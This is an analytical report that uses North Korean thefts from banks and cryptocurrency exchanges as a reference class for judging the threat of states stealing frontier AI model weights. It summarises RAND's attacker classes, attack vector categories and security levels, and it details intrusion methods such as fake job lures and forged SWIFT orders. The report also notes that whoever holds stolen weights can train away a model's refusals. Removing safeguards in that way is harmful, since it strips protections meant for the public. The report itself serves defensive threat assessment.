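# State Theft of Cryptocurrency and Bank Funds as a Guide to the Threat to AI Model Weights

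## Model weights, stolen money and the states that might take either

Hackers working for North Korea have stolen billions of dollars from banks and cryptocurrency companies since the mid-2010s, and investigators have described many of the thefts in indictments, official warnings and technical reports. Over the same period, a few companies have built artificial intelligence (AI) systems that governments now regard as strategic assets. The core of each system is a file of numbers, called the model weights, and a state that copied the file could run the system itself. It is hard to estimate directly how skilled, patient and determined such a state would be, because no confirmed case of a state stealing weights seems to be public, so the thefts of money are the closest available evidence.

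### Why a copy of the weights is enough

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, turns the user's text into numbers, then multiplies and adds them through many layers to calculate a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The model's architecture sets the order of these operations. Its weights are the numbers it multiplies by, and the largest models have many billions of them. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts well, and the trained weights contain what it has learned.

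Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, estimated that a leading model's weights take up several terabytes, which would fit on one large hard drive, and judged exfiltration (moving the data out without permission) "non-trivial but possible". Weights are mostly stored on servers in data centres. Thiergart (2025), who co-leads an industry task force on protecting AI, said in the talk *Security* that some were also on researchers' own laptops in the spring of 2025.

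To run a stolen copy, a thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by RAND, an American research institute. The thief might work out the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer has already paid for training, which is the expensive part. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens, or word fragments. At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens. The thief also avoids paying for talent and infrastructure, which these 2024 figures leave out, as Sella Nevo, who led the study, pointed out in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*.

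This is why Toner and RAND both call model weights "crown jewels", and why AI companies give priority to protecting them. Other secrets are arguably as important. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the RAND study, argues that a stolen training method can improve every later model the thief builds, while a stolen weight file provides only one model. But a thief needs chips, data and engineers to do much with a method, and can use stolen weights immediately. Weights are also easier to defend, because few employees need to read the numbers themselves, whereas an engineer can memorize an architecture and leave with it.

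The harm may reach well beyond the owner. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, both warn that whoever holds the weights can train the refusals away. The original file also stays in place after a theft, so the owner will not find anything missing.

### Payment orders, keys and wallets

Money in a bank is an entry in the bank's books, and banks in different countries send each other messages asking for those entries to be changed. SWIFT, a cooperative based in Belgium, carries the messages but never holds the money. Suppose a bank in Nairobi has to pay dollars to a company in Chicago. A clerk enters the order on the bank's SWIFT system, and a colleague with a separate login usually has to approve it. The message goes to the bank in New York where the Nairobi bank keeps its dollars. Software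 there verifies that the order comes from the Nairobi bank, and the New York bank then debits the Nairobi bank's account and sends the money to the company's bank.

The verification identifies only the bank that sent the order. It cannot distinguish a clerk from an intruder using the clerk's login, so much of the security depends on that bank's computers and staff. However, several banks handle the payment along the way, and any of them may query it, hold it or try to recall it.

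Cryptocurrency has no such intermediaries. Thousands of computers keep copies of a public ledger, the blockchain, which records how much each address holds. Each address has a private key, a secret number short enough to write on a slip of paper. The owner's software signs each payment with the key, and the computers check the signature and record the transfer. Anyone who has the key can spend the coins at that address. Nobody can ordinarily reverse a transfer, though a company that receives stolen coins may freeze them.

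A private key is a good analogy for AI weights in one respect, because both are only information and a copy works as well as the original. But a typical key is 32 bytes, and a weights file of several terabytes is about a hundred billion times as large.

A wallet is the software or device that stores keys and signs transactions with them. Exchanges, the companies through which most people buy and trade coins, spread their customers' money over several wallets. A hot wallet stays online so that the exchange can pay out withdrawals at any hour. A prudent exchange leaves only a small share of its funds there and keeps the rest in cold wallets, whose keys stay on equipment with no internet connection until staff bring them into use. Either kind can be a multisignature wallet, which releases funds only when a fixed number of key holders, say three out of five, have signed. Security engineers call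 the general form of this control multi-party authorisation.

At a large exchange, an internal system called a signing service automatically signs the thousands of withdrawals made each day. It checks each request against the exchange's rules before approving the payment. An intruder may therefore not need to steal a key. It can be enough to control the requests that reach the signing service, or what the human signers of a cold wallet see on their screens.

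### The North Korean state as a thief

North Korea runs much of its hacking through the military intelligence service long known abroad as the Reconnaissance General Bureau. In 2016, security companies gave the name Lazarus Group to the hackers behind the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, and the name now covers several teams with different jobs. When the US Treasury sanctioned Lazarus in 2019, it also sanctioned two subgroups, one of which, Bluenoroff, specialised in stealing from financial institutions.

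TraderTraitor is a narrower term, which US agencies introduced in 2022 for a set of malicious applications that posed as cryptocurrency tools. The FBI now applies it to the activity it blames for the thefts from two exchanges, Bybit in February 2025 and Binance in October 2026, the second worth more than $6 billion. Usage is still loose. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, treats TraderTraitor as a hacking group, while Radcliffe, in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*, treats it as an ongoing campaign. The difference matters when counting the people involved, because a campaign can draw on more than one team.

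North Korea's motive is clearer than the structure of its hacking units. The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and in 2016 and 2017 it extended them to coal, iron, seafood, textiles and the labour of North Koreans abroad, which had been among the main sources of foreign currency. American measures also shut the country out of the dollar banking system. Stolen cryptocurrency avoids both obstacles and makes North Korea's hacking units a source of revenue, while most governments treat theirs as an expense. As Radcliffe notes, US agencies have repeatedly warned that stolen cryptocurrency has become a major source of funding for the country's weapons programmes.

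The state's spending to get that revenue is much less certain. RAND repeats an allegation that cyber operations take 10 to 20 per cent of the military budget, or around $400 million to $800 million, but the figure comes from a 2015 BBC report about a defector's warnings.

### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Comparing a raid on an exchange with an attack on an AI laboratory requires a common measure, and the RAND study offers one. Nevo and his colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and security staff from leading AI companies, and compiled 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct techniques that could bring a thief closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

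- running unauthorised code, for example through a zero-day (a software flaw that its maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed)
- compromising existing credentials, by social engineering among other means
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing that system, for instance by finding a less secure copy of the data
- exploiting weaknesses peculiar to AI software
- gaining unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or signals that leak from equipment
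- entering buildings or handling machines physically
- supply-chain compromise, through software or suppliers that the laboratory trusts
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and the planting of job candidates

Most of these techniques have precedents in real attacks. Attackers differ in which ones they can carry out, so the study also sorts operations into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce the definitions unchanged.

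| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | What the attackers start with | Typical operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Amateur attempt |
| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Professional, opportunistic effort |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, no access | Cybercrime syndicate; also insiders, who have fewer resources but real access |
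| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources, such as legal cover and interception of communications | Standard operation by a leading state institution |
| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

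The OC classes are thresholds on a continuum, and each includes the abilities of those below it. They describe operations, and a single state can mount operations of more than one class. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of operations that the most capable states give highest priority. North Korea therefore has no single class, but one can ask which class a particular theft required and what capabilities the thieves might have had in reserve.

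Five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes of attacker. For each class, the experts rated every vector from 1 to 5 by how likely a single operation using it was to succeed against an average technology company with only basic protection. A defence against a vector generally went into the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1 for that vector, and further rounds of consultation adjusted the result. For example, multi-party authorisation for sensitive access to the weights starts at SL3, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave the weight store start at SL4.

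RAND words the higher security levels more cautiously. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs. An SL4 system should likely stop most standard operations by leading state institutions. For SL5, RAND requires only that someone could plausibly claim the system would withstand most top-priority efforts by the strongest of those institutions. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times account that places both companies at or just below SL3.

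The scale is least certain for state attackers. RAND's experts agreed fairly well about what OC1 to OC3 attackers can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably out of reach for the first three classes and feasible for at least one of the top two, so the step from SL3 to SL4 depends partly on judgements about which the experts disagreed. Evidence from real state operations is therefore useful.

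### Thefts of money as a reference class

Evidence from thefts of weights would be better still, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented cases as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. RAND cites leaks of model weights from Meta and the French company Mistral, but no public evidence ties a state to either leak. Toner's list of known thefts from the AI industry contains other kinds of secrets: internal discussions of OpenAI's methods in 2023, chip documents that a Google engineer took in 2022 and 2023, and four terabytes of data from Mercor, a supplier of training data, in the spring of 2026. The Mercor theft suggests that the large size of a weight file would not protect it by itself.

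Official accusations in 2026 have mostly concerned distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A White House memorandum from April, quoted by the think tank CNAS (2026), alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by entities based mainly in China. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI made a similar charge against Chinese AI companies in September. Distillation works through accounts that the victim offers commercially, and Toner says explicitly that it cannot capture a whole model. An unconfirmed Semafor story, as summarised by the aggregator Tokenfeed, comes closer to weight theft. It said US officials feared that a China-linked group had gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model, though access to a model is not possession of its weights.

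This evidence does not rule out a successful theft of model weights by a state. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by highly resourced states had never become public. RAND therefore warns that an estimate based only on detected operations will be too low. Thefts of money are harder to hide than espionage because the victim's accounts no longer balance and, with cryptocurrency, anyone can see the transfers.

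To estimate the risk of an event that has never happened, forecasters often start with a reference class, a set of similar past cases. State thefts from banks and exchanges can serve as one for the theft of weights. Each well-documented case gives some indication of how many people took part, how long they waited and which defences they overcame, and forecasters can compare those findings with RAND's classes. They then need to adjust the estimate for differences in the asset and the attacker. Weights are far bulkier than a key, and a thief cannot simply spend them. The state most interested in a frontier model may also have more people than North Korea and less need of cash. Finally, the estimate has to allow for abilities that the thieves did not need, since a team that gets into an exchange with a false job offer may be capable of much more than that theft required.

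## Gathering the record of thefts and judging its gaps

Nobody keeps a complete register of state thefts. The evidence comes from prosecutors, police, diplomats, companies that were robbed, and firms that trace cryptocurrency. Each sees a different part of a theft and has its own reasons to publish, so an analyst needs to know who produced a figure before using it.

### Who records the thefts

Indictments have the most detail about the people involved. The US Justice Department used about 100 search warrants, covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts, to build its 2018 case against Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer. In a second case, made public in 2021, prosecutors charged Park and two colleagues with trying to steal or extort more than $1.3 billion. However, prosecutors need only probable cause to bring charges, and no defence lawyer has challenged the evidence in court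 because the defendants are out of reach. Indictments also take years, so they cover the bank thefts of the 2010s better than recent thefts from exchanges.

The FBI publicly attributes thefts quickly but explains little of its reasoning. It blamed North Korea for the Binance theft two days after it happened. According to Radcliffe, the FBI's alert gave the conclusion, the laundering routes investigators expected and a list of addresses for companies to block. The conclusion deserves weight because the FBI can use evidence that private analysts lack, but outsiders cannot retrace the reasoning.

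For years the broadest overview came from the UN Panel of Experts, which monitored the sanctions on North Korea and had Chinese and Russian members. In its last report, in March 2024, the Panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. The Associated Press noted that some of the Panel's information came from unidentified UN members. Russia then vetoed the Panel's renewal. Japan's UN ambassador called the loss deplorable in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador YAMAZAKI Kazuyuki* (Yamazaki, 2026).

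The United States and ten allies have since set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its report, *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), lists 40 thefts between January 2024 and September 2025, with the date, the victim, the sum and usually the hacking group. 38 North's *Assessing the MSMT's DPRK IT Worker Threat Report* (2025) ranks it among the most comprehensive overviews of North Korea's cyber operations. The team counts only thefts it can attribute with high certainty. But many of the report's footnotes cite only information from a participating state, which readers cannot check, and some of its figures are inconsistent. The text attributes at least $33.5 million to a group called CryptoCore, while the tables list seven thefts by the group totalling $82 million.

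A robbed company knows its own systems best, but it also has customers and regulators to reassure. After the 2024 theft from the Indian exchange WazirX, investigators found no sign of intrusion on the three WazirX devices that had approved the payment, and the outside firm that shared control of the wallet disputed the blame. Investigators can also be wrong at first. They initially mistook at least five major exchange hacks for inside jobs because the thieves knew so much about the victims, according to the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, a 2026 industry study.

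TRM Labs and Chainalysis trace stolen coins across public blockchains and sell tracing software and services to police forces, banks and exchanges. Publishing alarming totals and being first to name a culprit are both good advertising for them. Their totals are easier to trust than their attributions, because rivals can recount the transfers on the public ledger. For the Binance theft, Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) and TRM Labs' *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance* give totals that differ by less than one per cent. But attributions rely on each firm's own database of who controls which address, which outsiders cannot audit. Chainalysis also helped the monitoring team compile its tables, so the team's figures do not independently confirm the company's.

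### Why the totals differ

TRM Labs' *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026, counts about $12.8 billion stolen in 100 incidents since 2017, $7.4 billion of it in 2026. Chainalysis counts more over a shorter period, $13.24 billion from 2021 to 29 October 2026, according to 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. 品傳媒 noted that the coverage it drew on did not make clear whether this total included Binance. It almost certainly does, because Chainalysis's total for all years up to the end of 2025 was $6.75 billion (Payment Expert, 2025), which leaves at least $6.5 billion for 2026.

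Some of the disagreement comes from how much certainty each organisation requires. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* gives nearly $800 million for 2024, counting only attacks the company could confidently attribute to North Korea. Chainalysis's figure for the same year, in Help Net Security's *Cryptocurrency hackers stole $2.2 billion from platforms in 2024*, is about two thirds higher. Elliptic, another tracing firm, knows of many thefts that resemble North Korea's work but lacks enough evidence to attribute them, and it believes victims never reported others, according to Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers stole over $2 billion in cryptocurrency this year* (2025).

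Counts also differ in whether they include small thefts. Taylor Monahan, an independent researcher cited in the *DPRK Crypto Threats Report*, has documented 263 incidents from 2016 to early 2026, including many thefts from individuals and small projects that most counts omit. Monahan's total of $6.75 billion still matches Chainalysis's for nearly the same years, presumably because small thefts add little money.

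Firms also revise their attributions. Chainalysis first attributed $1.0 billion of thefts in 2023 to North Korea, then cut the figure to $660.5 million after deciding that some large hacks were probably unrelated. Some errors are simple slips, as when Larsen (2026), in *Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) Second Report Launch Event*, gave the team's total for 2024 as $1.9 billion instead of the report's $1.19 billion.

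| Period | Who counted | Sum | Thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2023 | UN Panel of Experts, via Associated Press | about $3 billion | 58 suspected |
| 2024 | TRM Labs | nearly $800 million | not given |
| 2024 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | $1.19 billion | 31 |
| 2024 | Chainalysis, via Help Net Security | $1.34 billion | 47 |
| January–September 2025 | Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team | $1.65 billion | 9 |
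| January–September 2025 | Elliptic, via Help Net Security | over $2 billion | more than 30 |
| 2025 | *DPRK Crypto Threats Report* | $2.06 billion | 79 |
| 2017–October 2026 | TRM Labs | $12.8 billion | 100 |
| 2021–October 2026 | Chainalysis, via 品傳媒 | $13.24 billion | not given |

The sums for 2025 are fairly close because they all include the nearly $1.5 billion stolen from Bybit. The numbers of thefts differ widely, even allowing for the different periods, so estimates of how often North Korea steals depend heavily on the source.

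### Five large thefts and 95 smaller ones

By TRM Labs' count, the thefts from Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion, or 71 per cent. The other 95 thefts average about $39 million each. The average for all 100 is $128 million, far more than most of the thefts. Binance accounts for half the total, and without it the average would be $65 million.

Even $39 million is probably well above the typical theft. The 31 thefts the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team lists for 2024 average $38 million, but their median is $5 million, and only six exceeded the average. Three thefts accounted for 70 per cent of the total.

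Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. The average of a sample depends mostly on whether it includes an extreme case, and 100 observations are too few to estimate the true average reliably. A forecaster who multiplies the average sum stolen by an expected number of thefts will get a figure that looks precise but could change greatly after the next large theft.

The amount stolen is also a poor measure of skill. In the monitoring team's tables, TraderTraitor carried out 14 of the 40 thefts and took 91 per cent of the money, but its hauls ranged from $2.3 million to $1.46 billion. The size of each haul depended on how much money was within reach as well as on the thieves' skill. North Korean IT workers, many of whom take remote jobs under false names, carried out another ten thefts that totalled only $23 million, so an average across both groups would not be typical of either.

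A frontier AI laboratory is a rare and valuable target, so the largest thefts are the closest comparisons. An estimate based on the typical theft would understate the capability of the attacker a laboratory should expect. The largest thefts are few, though, and five cases can show what North Korea is able to do but not how often it would succeed.

North Korea's share of all value stolen in crypto hacks has clearly grown since 2020, but most of the latest jump comes from the Binance theft. TRM puts the share at 7 per cent in 2020, about 35 per cent in 2024 and 85 per cent in 2026 up to the end of October. RYT9's Thai news report *แฮกเกอร์เกาหลีเหนือโกยเงิน 643 ล้านดอลลาร์จากการขโมยคริปโทฯ ครึ่งปีแรก* gives 66 per cent for the first half of 2026. If North Korea's $7.4 billion is 85 per cent of the total, thieves of all kinds took about $8.7 billion. Without Binance, North Korea took roughly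 $1.0 billion out of $2.3 billion, or 44 per cent.

### How investigators name a culprit

Investigators look for evidence on the victim's computers and on the blockchain. On the computers, they look for malware, servers and false identities known from earlier attacks. SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack* (2024) describes how the FBI, working with Japanese police, attributed the DMM Bitcoin theft to TraderTraitor. The thieves had disguised a malicious script as a pre-employment test, and the monitoring team describes a similar trick in the Bybit case.

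Analysts look on the blockchain for reused addresses and familiar laundering habits. Chainalysis named TraderTraitor about eight hours after money began leaving Binance, based on the transfers it had seen. According to 品傳媒's summary of the evidence, the thieves mixed the Binance money with the proceeds of a September theft from Bitget, which investigators had also blamed on North Korea. They sent funds through addresses they had used before and made thousands of transfers in a short time, which suggests automation. Many of the addresses received exactly one TRX, the Tron network's coin, before larger sums arrived.

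Some of these clues are stronger than others. Anyone can see the one-coin payments on the public ledger and copy them. Mixed funds are harder to fake, because whoever combined the two hauls had to control both. But that person could have been a money launderer working for two sets of thieves. The argument also depends on the attribution of the Bitget theft, so a mistake there could spread to later cases.

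Malware can also contain false clues. The hackers who disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics planted a forged trace of Lazarus code in their software, and US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Elliptic told SecurityWeek (2025) that attribution is "not an exact science" and combines blockchain analysis, laundering patterns and intelligence sources. The FBI and both tracing firms attributed the Binance theft to North Korea, which makes its responsibility very likely, though they may have relied on some of the same evidence.

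North Korea denies involvement in the Binance hack. Kim Yo Jong, the sister of the country's leader, dismissed the FBI's announcement as "a trite provocation" (Kim and Kim, 2026, *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe*) and called the American claims a grave violation of North Korea's sovereignty (Xinhua, 2026, *Senior DPRK official slams U.S. for defamation over Binance heist*). Neither article quotes her disputing a particular address or transfer. The denial is weak evidence either way, because North Korea has denied most such accusations and would have reason to deny this one whether or not it was guilty.

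### What the record leaves out

Copying a file leaves nothing missing, so the lack of publicly known weight thefts is much weaker evidence that none have happened than a similar lack of bank robberies would be. Suppose, for illustration, that states had stolen weights three times. If each theft had a one-in-ten chance of becoming public, the chance that all three would stay secret is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 per cent. If each had a nine-in-ten chance, that chance would fall to one in a thousand.

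Failed attempts rarely become public, so nobody can calculate a success rate from the list of thefts. The monitoring team does give partial figures for CryptoCore, whose hackers posed as recruiters and human resources managers in 2024 and approached more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies. The team names three companies that suffered major losses as a result. That is roughly one company for every 400 people approached, and the true rate may be higher because the team's list of victims is incomplete. The proportion of companies that resisted is unknown. A record of successful thefts also gives much better evidence of which defences failed than of which ones worked, and the thieves may have abandoned the hardest targets early.

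North Korea's dominance of the record also biases it. Analysts identify a culprit by comparing a new theft with old ones, and they have far more examples from North Korea than from any other government. A theft by a state with no such history could easily go unsolved or be mistaken for ordinary crime.

### State-linked thefts outside North Korea

Few public cases involve hackers linked to other states, and these are harder to interpret than North Korea's. In December 2022 the US Secret Service told NBC News that APT41, a hacking group with links to the Chinese state, had stolen at least $20 million in US pandemic relief, including small-business loans and unemployment benefits. It is unclear whether Beijing ordered the theft or received the money. US prosecutors have accused alleged members of hacking for personal profit, and security researchers also link the group to espionage for the state.

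The other case is an accusation by China against the United States. In December 2020, someone took about 127,000 bitcoin from LuBian, a bitcoin-mining operation with facilities in China and Iran. The coins sat almost untouched until 2024. In October 2025, US prosecutors announced that the government held about the same number of bitcoin, then worth some $15 billion, and asked a court to confiscate them as the proceeds of fraud by Chen Zhi, a businessman based in Cambodia. The following month, China's National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center alleged that American state hackers had carried out the 2020 theft, arguing that ordinary criminals would not have left the coins alone for so long.

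The long wait is suggestive, but it does not identify the thief. The US government could have obtained the coins from whoever took them, and prosecutors did not explain how they gained control of the bitcoin. If the allegation were true, this one operation would be worth more at 2025 prices than everything TRM attributes to North Korea. The public did not learn of the theft until August 2025, when the tracing firm Arkham described it, so even an enormous loss of money can stay hidden for more than four years if the victim keeps quiet.

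## Bank thefts through the SWIFT network

The February 2016 theft from Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, is probably the best-documented bank robbery by a state. Hackers ordered transfers of $951 million and got away with $81 million. Court documents and journalists' interviews describe almost every step of the operation, from the hackers' first research on the bank to the Philippine casinos, beyond which the money could not be traced.

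### A year inside Bangladesh Bank

According to *Criminal Complaint* (Shields, 2018), the FBI affidavit that supported the first charges against Park Jin Hyok, the hackers were looking at the websites of banks in Bangladesh by 7 October 2014. On 29 January 2015 they emailed 16 addresses at Bangladesh Bank, posing as a job seeker named Rasel Ahlam, with a link to what looked like a CV. In February they sent a second batch of emails to ten recipients. At least three of the bank's computers tried to download the file. By March the hackers had moved further into the network and installed a backdoor, a program that let them return at will and disguised its messages as ordinary encrypted traffic.

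In May 2015 accomplices opened four accounts at a Manila branch of RCBC, a large Philippine bank. White and Lee report in *The Lazarus heist* that the applicants used fake driving licences and all claimed the same job title and salary. The accounts then sat untouched for months with $500 in each.

The hackers do not seem to have reached the computer that ran the bank's SWIFT connection until January 2016. According to a Reuters investigation by Das and Spicer, the hackers obtained the login of one of the bank's SWIFT operators and made several brief test runs between 24 January and 2 February.

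The hackers may have waited so long partly because they were busy with other targets, rather than out of patience alone. They were inside banks in Vietnam and the Philippines that winter. One of their failed attempts to log in to Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT computer used the name of a South American currency exchange they were also targeting, apparently because they had confused the two jobs. White and Lee think the hackers needed the time to arrange an escape route for the money, but the Manila accounts were open by May, nine months before the theft.

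They may also have had no way to reach the SWIFT computer before the winter. A Bangladeshi police expert told Das and Spicer that the bank had no firewall and had connected its SWIFT computers with second-hand $10 switches. The expert thought the hackers might have exploited these weaknesses after the bank added a new payment system in November 2015. The delay could therefore reflect patience, a shortage of people or a technical obstacle.

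No one has established whether a bank employee helped the thieves. A SWIFT executive raised the possibility soon after the theft, and a Bangladeshi government panel said in May 2016 that it suspected some insider involvement, without giving details. The break-in as the FBI describes it would have been possible without an insider. Bangladesh's police have yet to file their report, which a Dhaka court postponed for the hundredth time on 25 November 2026, according to the Bangladeshi news site bdnews24.com (2026). If an insider did help, the theft required less technical skill than it appears, but the thieves were also able to recruit bank staff.

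### Thirty-five payment orders

The hackers had to learn how Bangladesh Bank created and approved its payments so that their orders would pass as genuine. They did not need a flaw in SWIFT's own software. They also had to learn how the bank recorded payments, because it automatically printed its SWIFT messages and kept a second copy in a database. The hackers disabled the printing and deleted their orders from the database.

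The hackers had adapted to a different routine at the Vietnamese bank two months earlier. Employees there read the records as PDF files, so the hackers altered the files as staff opened them. Shields also describes a person using a North Korean internet address who, before thefts in the same campaign, visited an online SWIFT user guide and looked up one intermediary bank's code and another's time zone.

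The date gave the thieves extra time. They sent the orders on the evening of Thursday 4 February, when most staff in Dhaka had gone home for the Friday and Saturday weekend. It was still Thursday morning at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York (the New York Fed), which held the bank's dollars. When Bangladesh Bank returned to work on Sunday, the New York Fed would be closed for the weekend, and Monday was the Lunar New Year holiday in the Philippines.

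The hackers knew much less about what the New York Fed expected. The Fed rejected all 35 orders because they lacked the names of the intermediary banks, so the hackers corrected the format and sent them again. The new orders were still unusual, since most were for individuals and Bangladesh Bank had paid no individuals through the Fed in the previous eight months. The bank also normally sent fewer than two orders per working day. The Fed nevertheless paid five of the new orders automatically, worth $101 million. Reuters (2016) reported that the Fed had blocked four of those five, worth $81 million, only hours earlier. The Fed's checks for unusual payments usually ran the day after a payment.

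That left 30 orders worth $850 million. The usual explanation for their failure is luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of an oil tanker and a shipping company under US sanctions against Iran. A person familiar with the Fed's handling of the case told Das and Spicer it was a "total fluke" that the Fed did not pay everything.

The same investigation contains evidence that luck was only part of the reason the other orders were not paid. Fed staff had queried 12 of the orders by the end of Thursday, partly because they named individuals, and Das and Spicer's sources say the word Jupiter raised the alarm only in Friday's full review. Four of the five orders the Fed had already paid also contained the word, so the word alone was not enough to stop a payment. Human review seems to have mattered at least as much as the false match, though the match made that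 review more urgent.

Nobody in Dhaka saw the Fed's questions as they came in. The first arrived at almost 4 a.m. local time, and the hackers had sabotaged the system that would have printed it. On Friday the duty manager assumed the printer had a routine fault. Staff finally printed the messages at about 12.30 p.m. on Saturday and discovered the theft, but the email address and telephone numbers on the Fed's website were for weekdays only. The Fed did not tell Bangladesh Bank that it had alerted the intermediary banks until Monday evening in New York, four days after the first order.

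One of the five payments, $20 million for a Sri Lankan charity, failed because a bank employee noticed that the hackers had misspelt "Foundation" as "Fundation". The other four, totalling $81 million, reached the accounts in Manila. According to White and Lee, $50 million of this went to two casinos, where accomplices gambled in private rooms for weeks to disguise its origin. Philippine money-laundering rules did not yet apply to casinos. A Philippine Senate committee found that the remaining $31 million went to a man who is believed to have left on a private jet. Bangladesh Bank has recovered about $15 million, and some $66 million is still missing.

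Investigators were also lucky. The hackers had scheduled one of their programs to erase itself at 6 a.m. on Saturday, but the erasure failed because the bank's staff had shut down the server on Friday. The program helped the FBI connect the theft to the attacks on Sony Pictures and other banks.

### The wider campaign

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020), from the second case against Park, lists similar thefts. The table adds what Shields and bdnews24.com report about money victims recovered.

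| Date | Bank | Sum the hackers ordered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | A bank in Vietnam | About €2 million sent, at least $3.4 million more attempted | Final loss not stated |
| February 2016 | Bangladesh Bank | $951 million | $81 million lost, about $15 million of it later recovered |
| July 2016 | A bank in Africa | $104.1 million | Receiving banks returned the money |
| October 2017 | Far Eastern International Bank, Taiwan | $60.1 million | Sent; final loss not stated |
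| January 2018 | Bancomext, Mexico | $110 million | Sent; final loss not stated |
| October 2018 | BankIslami, Pakistan (cash machines) | $6.1 million | Accomplices collected the cash |
| February 2019 | A bank in Malta | $6.4 million and €7.1 million | Sent; final loss not stated |

Two other intrusions produced no money. A bank in the Philippines discovered the hackers before they could send any orders. In October 2016 the hackers took over the website of Poland's financial regulator and used it to infect the computers of banks whose staff visited it. The FBI found no evidence of fraudulent transfers, but the intrusion shows that the group could reach well-defended targets through an organisation those targets trusted.

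The hackers became more destructive in Mexico. After sending the orders from Bancomext, they released malware on more than 400 of its computers. According to the indictment, they sometimes did this to hide how they had got in. A bank restarting its computers would presumably also be slower to notice a missing payment.

In the cash-machine thefts, the hackers took control of the computers that a bank used to approve withdrawals, and made them accept fraudulent requests while accomplices waited at the machines. Nobody can recall banknotes, so this method avoided the main weakness of the SWIFT thefts. But the proceeds depended on how many people the thieves could send and how much cash the machines held. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyberattacks* (2021) names Ghaleb Alaumary, a Canadian-American who organised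 teams in North America to launder money from BankIslami and a bank in India. He also helped to launder the proceeds of the Maltese theft, and agreed to plead guilty.

The same announcement puts the attempted SWIFT thefts at more than $1.2 billion, about three quarters of it from Bangladesh Bank. Krebs on Security's *U.S. Indicts North Korean Hackers in Theft of $200 Million* (2021) puts the amount actually stolen, from banks and all other victims, at roughly $200 million. The losses from Bangladesh Bank and BankIslami, together with three cryptocurrency thefts in the indictment, come to $199 million. The $200 million can therefore include almost none of the $170 million sent from Taiwan and Mexico, which suggests that the banks stopped or recovered most of it. If so, the thieves kept about 7 per cent of what they tried to take through SWIFT.

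This low rate is a poor measure of their ability to break in, because at every bank in the table they gained control of the systems that approved payments or withdrawals. Other institutions, which had their own staff and checks and several days to send the money back, saved most of it. The bank cases therefore make it easier to separate skill at intrusion from skill at collecting the proceeds than the later cryptocurrency thefts do.

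For AI weights, the hackers' intrusion into the banks is more relevant than the transfers that followed, because a thief who has copied a weight file does not need another company to approve the transfer, and nobody can recall the copy. The 7 per cent figure reflects how well banks recover money, so it is a poor estimate of the chance that a weight theft would succeed. A better measure would be how often the hackers gained control of the system they were targeting, but the court documents do not record this.

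### Tighter controls and the turn to cryptocurrency

Spicer and Finkle (2016) report in *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New York Fed feared such cyber attacks* that New York Fed security officials had worried for years about lax security at foreign central banks, but judged a theft through those banks' accounts unlikely. After the Bangladesh theft, the Fed set up a 24-hour emergency line for its roughly 250 account holders, according to Das and Spicer's source.

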